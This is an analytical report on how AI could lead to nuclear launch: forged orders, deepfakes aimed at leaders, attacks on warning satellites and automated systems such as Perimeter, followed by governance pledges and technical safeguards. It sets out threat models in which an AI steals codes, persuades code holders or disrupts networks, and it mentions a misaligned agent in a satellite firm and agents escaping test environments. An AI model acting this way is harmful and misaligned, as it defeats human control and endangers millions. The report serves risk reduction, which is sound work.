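Bad advice from an AI still leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it. In principle, an AI could also send a launch order itself, trick leaders or officers into giving one, or damage a state's warning and command links so badly that the state launches its weapons for fear of losing them. A government could also create the danger itself by automating part of a launch. There is no public case of an AI causing or attempting a nuclear launch, so any judgement has to rest on how the systems work, interviews with specialists and a few experiments.

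### Sending the order directly

Armed forces try to keep the networks that carry launch orders separate from the internet, so an AI in a company's data centre has no direct connection to them. Separation makes an intrusion much harder but doesn't rule it out. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, as evidence that cutting a system off from the internet is not enough to protect it.

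An intruder would then need the secret codes that crews check and that unlock most American weapons. Greater intelligence would not help an AI much, because nobody can work out a secret code from general knowledge. The AI would have to steal the codes or get somebody to reveal them.

The two-person rule would stop a single officer deceived by an AI, but it is less useful against an order that passes every check, because crews train to carry out such orders quickly. Governments can't keep adding barriers, since a genuine order has to get through within minutes.

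Still, these barriers have little in common, so one flaw is unlikely to defeat them all. RAND, an American research organisation, considered unauthorised control by an AI in a 2025 report on extinction risk. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND discussed it as something that might happen in a future where nuclear safeguards were weak. For the United States, a forged order is probably the least likely of the four routes. Other nuclear states publish less about their barriers, so this judgement is less certain for them.

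### Deceiving the people who can give the order

If a president ordered a launch because of a lie, the order would pass all these checks. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations examines this danger in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). Deepfakes are realistic but false videos, images or recordings made or altered with AI. Dumbacher notes that US law does not require the president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike, even a first strike.

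In 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a widely shared deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another made people believe that President Putin had announced a full mobilisation. Both could deceive a public that had little other information, but a fake about a nuclear attack would have to convince officials who have satellites and radar.

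After a warning, however, Dumbacher writes that those officials may look not only at sensor data but also at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. A fake could mislead them there, or it could reach the president directly. She notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. In her examples, a leader who has watched a fake video mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an attack on American allies.

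RAND's report distinguishes between "soft" disinformation, such as messages that make an adversary seem intent on war, and "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data. Anyone can produce the soft kind, but a video produces no radar echo or heat that a satellite could detect. The hard kind would be far more convincing, but it requires access to the sensors or the computers that process their data.

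Soft disinformation could still make a false alarm more believable. In the invented early-warning example, a fake that made leaders think an attack was 100 times more likely would raise their estimate of the chance that a single sensor's alarm was real from 1% to about 50%. The forger would have to wait for a false alarm or cause one, which is much harder than making a video. But if a crisis lasts for months and fakes keep appearing, one is more likely to coincide with a false alarm.

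Disinformation can also push states towards war without any alarm. In an article summarised by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that Moscow's disinformation campaign in October 2022 about a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material, risked a war between Russia and NATO. True but misleading information could also raise nuclear risk, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased* (2026). Deepfake detectors would not help against a real video of missile launchers labelled with the wrong date.

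*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. Several worried about "good decisions based on bad information". They described how an adversary might combine social media, false news, poisoned data and attacks on selected sensors to mislead the president. The aim might be to provoke a mistaken retaliation or, equally, to make the president doubt a real warning or the loyalty of the forces. One interviewee added that a polished briefing written by an LLM could give the impression that staff had checked and weighed its contents when they hadn't.

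The interviews cover a range of opinions, which Shaw and colleagues say are not a consensus, and they don't provide a probability. Deception is clearly easier to attempt than forging a launch order, and impostors have already used cloned voices to contact foreign ministers. It is much less clear that a deception could get past the checks and advisers' doubts and lead to a launch. The president can also wait until after the first explosions to respond, and a fake attack would be exposed when none occurred.

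Officers are easier to reach than presidents. Shaw and colleagues cite a study in which a computer model needed as few as 500 social media actions to predict people's behaviour better than their spouses could. An adversary could use such predictions to deceive, harass or distract many members of the nuclear forces at once. The US vets these people for poor judgement and divided loyalties, but the vetting was not designed for an adversary who targets thousands of them through their phones. However, none of them could launch without a valid order, so a campaign against them is more likely to weaken a state's ability to retaliate than to cause an unauthorised launch.

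### Making a state fear that it is being disarmed

A state that expects to lose its weapons may decide to use them first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, warns that AI could increase the pressure to strike first by helping an attacker find previously hidden missiles or submarines. This worry dates back to at least 2018, when the World Economic Forum described a RAND paper on how computers might undermine the basic rules of deterrence and lead people into devastating decisions.

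An AI could also add to the fear by disabling the satellites and radio links that provide warning and carry orders. The risk is greatest where nuclear and conventional forces share this equipment. In a conventional war, each side has good reason to disable the satellites that guide the other's drones. If those satellites also carry nuclear warnings or orders, disabling them weakens the other side's nuclear forces too, whatever the attacker intended.

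Commercial satellites extend the problem to private companies. In the 1990s governments operated fewer than 500 satellites, but by November 2025 SpaceX alone had more than 8,000 in orbit, according to Shaw and colleagues. Its Starlink service has been important to Ukraine's war effort, and the US government increasingly uses a defence version called Starshield. The Federation of American Scientists reports proposals to include commercial systems in America's future nuclear command network.

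Suppose two nuclear states are fighting a conventional war, and one disables a commercial satellite network because the other's drones depend on it. The second state also uses the network as a backup link to its missile bases, so its commanders can't tell whether the enemy wanted to stop the drones or is about to destroy the missiles. A misaligned AI agent inside the satellite company could cause the same outage for reasons unrelated to the war, and the commanders might mistake it for an attack.

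Large commercial networks are also harder to destroy, because they have thousands of small satellites rather than a few big ones, and a company that launches rockets every week can replace its losses. Shaw and colleagues therefore recommend such networks as a way to make nuclear communications more resilient. These strengths protect well against missiles but much less against a faulty software update, which could affect every satellite in the network at once. A commercial network is probably safest when used as one link among several that work differently.

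Some experimental evidence suggests that people would attack command systems if they could. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames in which officers, officials and academics from several countries faced a tense crisis. Many of those who could hack the enemy's nuclear command system did so, which suggests that few players thought of nuclear command as off limits. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. These percentages don't prove that the ability caused the attacks, since groups without it might also have launched.

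Even a successful attack on nuclear forces need not lead to a nuclear launch. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian air bases and reportedly damaged or destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Russia could still see what was happening and still had its missiles and submarines. Losing its warning satellites and its links to those forces on the same night would be much more alarming.

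Provoking a launch by disabling satellites seems more plausible than forging an order, because it requires no codes and nobody has to believe a forgery. The satellites would really be lost, and the state would be unsure only of the cause. States with submarines that can survive an attack have the strongest reason to wait until they know more.

### Automation that a state builds itself

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is the best-known partly automated system for launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built it during the Cold War in case an attack killed the country's leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once somebody had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership, and if not, it gave launch authority to an official in a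 protected bunker.

A person therefore still had a part in the launch, but it is unclear how free that person was to refuse. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' report, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology writes that Perimeter would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. This is consistent with a person taking part, since the official in the bunker was not one of the leaders. There appears to be no reliable public information on whether Russia has the system switched on today or has added AI to it.

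Perimeter would also have made a communications failure more dangerous. Losing the communications link was one of its two main conditions for a launch, so during an outage a launch would have depended only on the sensors and whoever was in the bunker.

Long explains why the Soviet Union wanted such a machine. The United States prepared for the death of its president by giving some commanders authority in advance and having a clear line of succession. The Soviet Union had no clear line of succession, and its civilians and military did not trust each other. Long suggests that a modern leader in the same position might be tempted by an AI that imitates his own decisions. Nobody knows whether such an imitation is possible or how faithful it would be. China and the United States have both rejected leaving nuclear decisions to AI alone.

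Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin nevertheless argued in 2019 that the US might need a dead hand, an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave so little time to react that a first strike could destroy the command system before anyone gave an order. Such a system might even make leaders more patient, because a president who was sure that retaliation would follow in any case would have less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

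But that patience depends on the machine being right, and hackers might trigger it or switch it off. The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that only gave advice. It estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it mostly information that fitted their existing fears. Schwartz and Horowitz say that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

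A state might also want automation to make its threats more believable. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to take seriously, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A machine doesn't take retaliation into account unless somebody programs it to.

To test this idea, Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Everyone first read a vague warning. Half then read that Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon and would make the final decision himself. The other half read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

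| Threat | Share who thought nuclear use likely if NATO defied it | Share willing to defy it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague warning | 35% | 54% |
| Explicit nuclear threat, of either kind | 56% | 45% |

Automation added to the effect of an explicit threat. People who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. The first group was also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% compared with 11%).

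Two more experiments, with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 British members of Parliament, used milder wording that did not give a computer the final decision. All three experiments provided some evidence that automation makes threats more credible or effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The participants from the public also thought that automated threats were more likely to cause accidental nuclear use, but the politicians did not.

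Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real state would find it hard to prove that its system was on, and its enemies might suspect a bluff. The imagined system is also more dangerous than Perimeter, which waited for a nuclear explosion. It would launch when a sensor reported an ordinary missile or aircraft, so a single false alarm could cause a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system, but their results suggest why an aggressive government might.

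If a state built such a system, an AI could start a nuclear war by mistake, without stealing a code or deceiving anyone. How likely this is depends almost entirely on what governments choose to build.

### How far nuclear war falls short of extinction

For a 2025 RAND report, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined whether an AI could kill every human being. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer, who led the work, wrote about it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

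Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and resulting cold. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Bombing the areas with the most material to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The team worried more about engineered diseases and powerful greenhouse gases, although it was unclear what an AI would contribute to releasing those gases.

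According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means to launch weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

A nuclear war would require few of these four conditions. An AI that deceived a president would need to be persuasive, but it would not need to want extinction or to survive the war. An AI that raised a false alarm by mistake would need none of the four. So although RAND's conclusion is good evidence that nuclear weapons alone would not end the species, it cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI is to cause a war that kills hundreds of millions of people.

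The reassurance about extinction also has limits. The Sociable quotes RAND's warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and that an attacker might combine methods, for example using nuclear weapons on people who had survived a disease. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI that had taken control of humanity could make some people kill others, and would have billions of years to finish. That is true if an AI has already taken control, but the objection then depends on how it could do so, which RAND's four requirements partly address.

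### Whether the barriers are getting weaker

The argument that a forged order is unlikely to succeed depends on today's barriers lasting, which critics can reasonably doubt. The United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over ten years on operating and modernising its nuclear forces, and new command and communications systems are a major part of the work. Much of the old equipment can't run modern AI, which also limits what an intruder could do with it. Each digital replacement may bring more connections, software updates and suppliers to check.

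AI systems are getting better at finding flaws in software. In 2026, agents escaped from test environments meant to isolate them, although those environments were not built to the standard of a nuclear network. Shaw and colleagues add that secrecy protects nuclear forces less than it used to, because phones, commercial satellites and data brokers reveal much about the people and places involved. They also cite Edward Geist of RAND, who expects AI to make it easier to plant false data in an enemy's systems than to detect it.

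Defenders can also use AI to search for security flaws, which the Federation of American Scientists lists among its safer uses in the nuclear forces. Modern equipment can have better encryption than the equipment it replaces. Some barriers don't depend on software. A smarter AI is no better at reading a code inside a sealed container, though it may be better at persuading the person who holds it. Requiring two officers to act together is also a weaker check if the same convincing lie reaches both.

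The critics are probably right that networks will become easier to attack if governments modernise carelessly, but codes and physical locks should hold up better. A government could also gradually weaken the barriers through its own decisions. Long considers it fairly low-risk to let AI find a working route for an order when an attack has damaged the usual ones. Such an AI could lose or delay an order but could not write a valid one. A later upgrade might let it reassign targets when a missile fails to launch. Long places this near the risky end of the scale, even if the AI first needs the president's authorisation. The codes would not protect against an error at that stage, because the president would have given a genuine order, but for a different attack.

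## Choosing rules and technical limits for nuclear command

Governments mostly respond to the risk of AI in nuclear command by promising to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Few people object to the principle, partly because it can mean very different things.

### What human control can mean

In the narrowest sense, a government's promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control means that a person must approve any launch. This rules out a machine that fires by itself, but it would have made no difference in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, when the decision already rested with people. A government could keep this promise and still launch because an AI's false warning persuaded the president to retaliate.

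Human control can also mean that a person can check the warning, which requires much more. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report on what states think operators of autonomous conventional weapons need. These needs include enough information about the weapon and the situation, and the ability to use their own judgement, change the mission and switch the system off. For missile warning, an officer would need the original sensor data, practice in reading it, enough time, and the authority to call the warning false. An officer with thirty seconds and one button can only approve the warning. Checking the warning also doesn't cover later steps, such as an AI's ranking of the president's options.

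The strictest rule would ban AI from certain functions, which a government would have to list. A Federation of American Scientists roundtable sorted nuclear uses of AI into eight groups: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing them. A government might allow AI in maintenance, for example, but forbid it in directing forces.

It would also have to define AI. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counts only systems trained on large amounts of data, while Mishra and Reiner also include programs that follow fixed rules. Under the broader definition, a ban on AI in missile warning could outlaw software that the United States has relied on for decades. The narrower definition would exempt rule-based programs, which can also raise false alarms. Neither version of the ban would cover a deepfake on the president's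 phone or an intelligence report that an LLM summarised at another agency.

Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike promises of human control. According to Su and colleagues, their officials worry that such promises make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a person orders it. The United States left such a promise out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. The officials' worry is reasonable as a concern about disarmament, but it is not evidence that human control makes an accidental launch more likely.

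### What governments have promised

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 is a statement of policy on AI in nuclear command. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo on risk assessment, the policy is that no use of AI may weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the forces carry out a president's nuclear decision. This protects the steps after the president has decided, but it doesn't require anybody to check what the president was told beforehand. Congress did not pass a bill introduced in 2023 that would have banned the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the government promised a human in the loop for actions that inform the decision as well, but a later administration can replace a policy review without asking Congress.

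On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the narrowest meaning of human control. France and Britain have a broader policy that covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which could include missile warning. But Su and colleagues note that no state has fully explained which actions are critical.

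The number of nuclear-armed states with some pledge depends on what counts as one. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea, which leaves five of the nine states with a pledge. Pakistan's is the weakest of the five, since it consists of signing an international blueprint on military AI. A looser definition could add Russia and India, bringing the total to seven. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that replacing a human in the decision is "currently impractical", and under India's rules only a political council can authorise nuclear use. Neither is really a promise about AI, and the word "currently" leaves Russia room to change its position.

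The most detailed international text is resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over all NC3 systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and calls for confidence-building measures. The resolution is not legally binding and doesn't define control or oversight.

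The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. Six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Since China, Pakistan and India abstained, no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

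These votes don't mean that the nine governments want machines to launch their weapons. RSIS reports that France, Britain and the United States objected because the text left out AI's possible benefits for NC3. They are right that it did, since it mentions opportunities only in disarmament, such as verifying that a state has given up its weapons. But that is a weak reason to reject the demand for human control, because all three already promise something similar. Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan said the resolution left out risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage their systems. Pakistan's first point is a good one, because commercial satellites and forged videos could both contribute to a launch.

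The American government has a wider objection to international rules on AI. It also voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That resolution passed anyway and led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering of its kind (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

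The nuclear-armed states have made little progress elsewhere. The five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without agreement in May 2026, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) adds that the conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons.

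On 19 November 2026, presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. Their declaration, printed in full in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), does not mention AI. It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could still take up AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the promise has no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good, which is too vague to count as a commitment on nuclear command.

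In December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and specifically mentioned early warning. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The General Assembly had the subject of resolution 80/23 on its agenda for late 2026, but there was no sign of a successor resolution by early December.

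| Commitment | What must stay under human control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US law, section 1638 | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| France and Britain | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | National policy |
| Resolution 80/23 | All of NC3 | Not binding, no nuclear-armed state in favour |
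| Shenzhen declaration, 2026 | AI not mentioned | Political statement |
| Parties to the ban treaty, 2026 | Nuclear command and early warning | A call on states that stayed away |

### Why pledges about software are hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, and they can weigh and measure nuclear material. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains that nuclear inspections depend on accounting for all the relevant material in a country. No equivalent measure of computing power reliably indicates danger.

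A promise about how a state uses software is even harder to check. Suppose a state invites inspectors to an exercise, where they watch an officer spend four minutes comparing an AI's warning with the radar data before approving it. A week later, an update makes the system approve warnings automatically if the officer doesn't respond within 30 seconds, but the building and the screens look the same. The state could show inspectors the code, but they couldn't be sure that the same code was running elsewhere. An enemy who saw the code could also look for flaws, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to accept that risk.

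A government may not know exactly what its own systems contain, because contractors supply and update much of the software. But its auditors can inspect secret systems, read the logs and question the officers. The Federation's roundtable report suggests that Congress use oversight and mandatory reporting in this way. Domestic checks would do little to reassure a rival, but they could show when a rule isn't being followed. Saltini and Pan, whom Su and colleagues quote, call pledges "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with benchmarks and a system of governance.

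Confidence-building measures try to reduce fear without full verification. Su and colleagues suggest several:

- States could describe to each other which uses of AI they would find most threatening.
- They could improve crisis hotlines like the one between Moscow and Washington, which dates from 1963.
- They could agree to ban nuclear weapons that travel and attack autonomously. The ban might have to include any drone or underwater vehicle able to carry a nuclear weapon, or states could relabel theirs as conventional.
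- They could agree on how to behave in dangerous encounters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for ships and aircraft in 1972.

Rules about behaviour are probably the easiest to monitor, because a state can observe a drone approaching its submarine even if it can't inspect the drone's software. Hotlines help even when states don't trust each other. A leader who receives a warning of attack that may be false can ask whether the other side has launched anything. The answer may be a lie, but the leader can compare it with the sensor data. Because AI can now copy a leader's voice, the hotline needs its own way to verify who is speaking.

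### Comparing the technical limits

A state can also limit its AI in ways that don't depend on other states' promises.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from other networks | An outside AI reaching the launch system | False warnings, bad advice, faulty updates |
| One-way data link | An AI altering the sensors' own records | False results sent in the permitted direction |
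| Independent testing | Use of a system with faults that testers can find | Rare events and later changes |
| Failure threshold | Continued use of a system known to be unreliable | Faults too rare to measure |
| New approval for each new use | Gradual spread into sensitive tasks | Informal use by staff |

A **one-way data link** is hardware that can send data in only one direction, for example because one side has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver. If a warning centre wants an AI to merge satellite and radar data, one link can carry a copy of the sensor data to the AI, and a second can carry the AI's results to a screen. The AI then can't change the original data, and it has no path to the network that carries launch orders. This is stronger than a password or a software rule, because software can't send data back through a link that has no transmitter at the receiving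 end. But the link doesn't filter out false warnings.

Isolation has the same gap, and it makes maintenance harder because someone has to carry updates in by hand. Those updates can contain faults or malicious code. Outside experts also can't easily examine isolated or secret systems. The Federation's roundtable report therefore proposes secure ways for developers, evaluators, military operators and national laboratories to work together on such systems.

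**Testing** has to fit the task. Participants in the roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate is weak evidence of how well a model would handle missile warning. They wanted tests to cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation, gradual changes in performance, and how the officers and the AI work as a team. LLMs gave very different results in simulated crises, which supports this advice.

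The Federation's memo proposes a standard framework for such tests in the United States. It would measure how often a model invents information in realistic conditions, how much its operators rely on it, and how both respond to simulated attacks. Five defence and energy bodies would write the framework, including Strategic Command and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads and already tests advanced AI models for nuclear risks. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it. The memo also recommends adding the Pentagon's AI office and advanced research agency (DARPA) to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements for the nuclear forces.

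This would be clearly better than buying the software like any other, but Strategic Command would be testing systems it wants to use. It knows the work best, so it should help design the tests. The final decision would be safer with a body that can reject a system without harming its own plans, perhaps the NNSA. The framework also has no pass mark for the tests.

**A failure threshold** supplies one, and the most useful threshold would apply to faults that two warning programs share. Suppose a government will accept at most one simultaneous false alarm from both programs in 1,000 years, and each program raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, the rate used in the earlier example. The first program will then raise about 36 false alarms in 1,000 years, and the second may repeat at most one of them, or about 2.7%. To be 95% confident that the overlap is below this limit, testers would have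 to cause about 110 false alarms in the first program without the second repeating any. If one simulated disturbance in 50 causes a false alarm in the first program, they would need about 5,500 disturbances. If the second program repeats one false alarm, the testers need about 170 in the first program instead of 110.

All this can be done on a computer, but the results are useful only if the simulated disturbances resemble real ones. Before an American warning radar mistook the rising Moon for a missile attack in 1960, nobody would have thought to simulate the Moon. The government must also decide in advance what happens when a system fails the test. If the officers have forgotten how to work without the AI, or if the old equipment is gone, commanders will be tempted to keep using a system they know to be faulty. Su and colleagues suggest that a shutdown mechanism could serve as a fail-safe,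 but shutting down the AI is safe only if the forces still have reliable warning without it.

The roundtable report also recommends "firebreaks", which stop a tool from moving into more sensitive work without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. For example, staff might first use a program to sort satellite photographs of a missile base, then to count the vehicles, and later to estimate whether the base is preparing to attack. Each step seems small, but the program ends up producing nuclear warnings without having been tested for that task.

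### Giving leaders more time

Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. If it waits for the first explosions instead, a false alarm is far less dangerous, whether it comes from an AI, a faulty chip or a forger.

The effect can be much larger than that of better software. In the invented example, suppose a president who may launch on warning would do so after one in ten false double alarms, while a president whose plans require waiting would do so after one in 1,000. The table shows how often a mistaken launch would then occur.

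| Warning programs | Launch on warning | Waiting for explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Second repeats 2.7% of the first's false alarms | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| Second repeats half of them | Once in about 550 years | Once in about 55,000 years |

Here, waiting with the worse software is more than five times as safe as launching on warning with the better software. Different assumptions would change the figures, but waiting also protects against faults nobody has found yet.

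The argument against giving up launch on warning is that doing so would weaken deterrence. Missiles in silos can't move, and an enemy knows where they are. If the enemy were sure they would stay there during an attack, it might hope to destroy most of them and suffer little in return. The threat to launch on warning means the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. On this view, giving up that threat would make an accidental war less likely but a deliberate one more likely.

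The argument for launch on warning is weaker for the United States, whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack, than for a state whose few missiles are all on land. AI could strengthen the argument over time. Su and colleagues warn that states that fear for the survival of their weapons may adopt launch on warning, and AI that finds hidden missiles would add to that fear. They also observe that the states with such policies seem to be growing more committed to them, so a general agreement to end launch on warning looks unlikely soon.

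A state can get some of the benefit without a public promise by secretly planning to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. The plan would help protect it from acting on a false alarm. Deterrence depends on what the enemy expects, and an enemy unaware of the plan would still have to consider that its missiles might hit empty silos. But a secret plan can't reassure a nervous rival, and a frightened president might ignore it. The state also has to decide who gives the order to retaliate if the first explosions kill its leaders. Otherwise it may be tempted to use an automatic system like Perimeter.

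A state could also take smaller steps, such as refusing to launch on a warning from only one kind of sensor, whatever confidence level the software reports. It could also require that any minutes the AI saves be used for discussion rather than for deciding sooner. A participant in the Federation's roundtable pointed out that slow human channels, such as talks between diplomats, give both sides a chance to step back. The Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy is meant to speed up AI adoption across the military, so officials would probably have to write an exception for nuclear decisions into the requirements before anybody designs the software.
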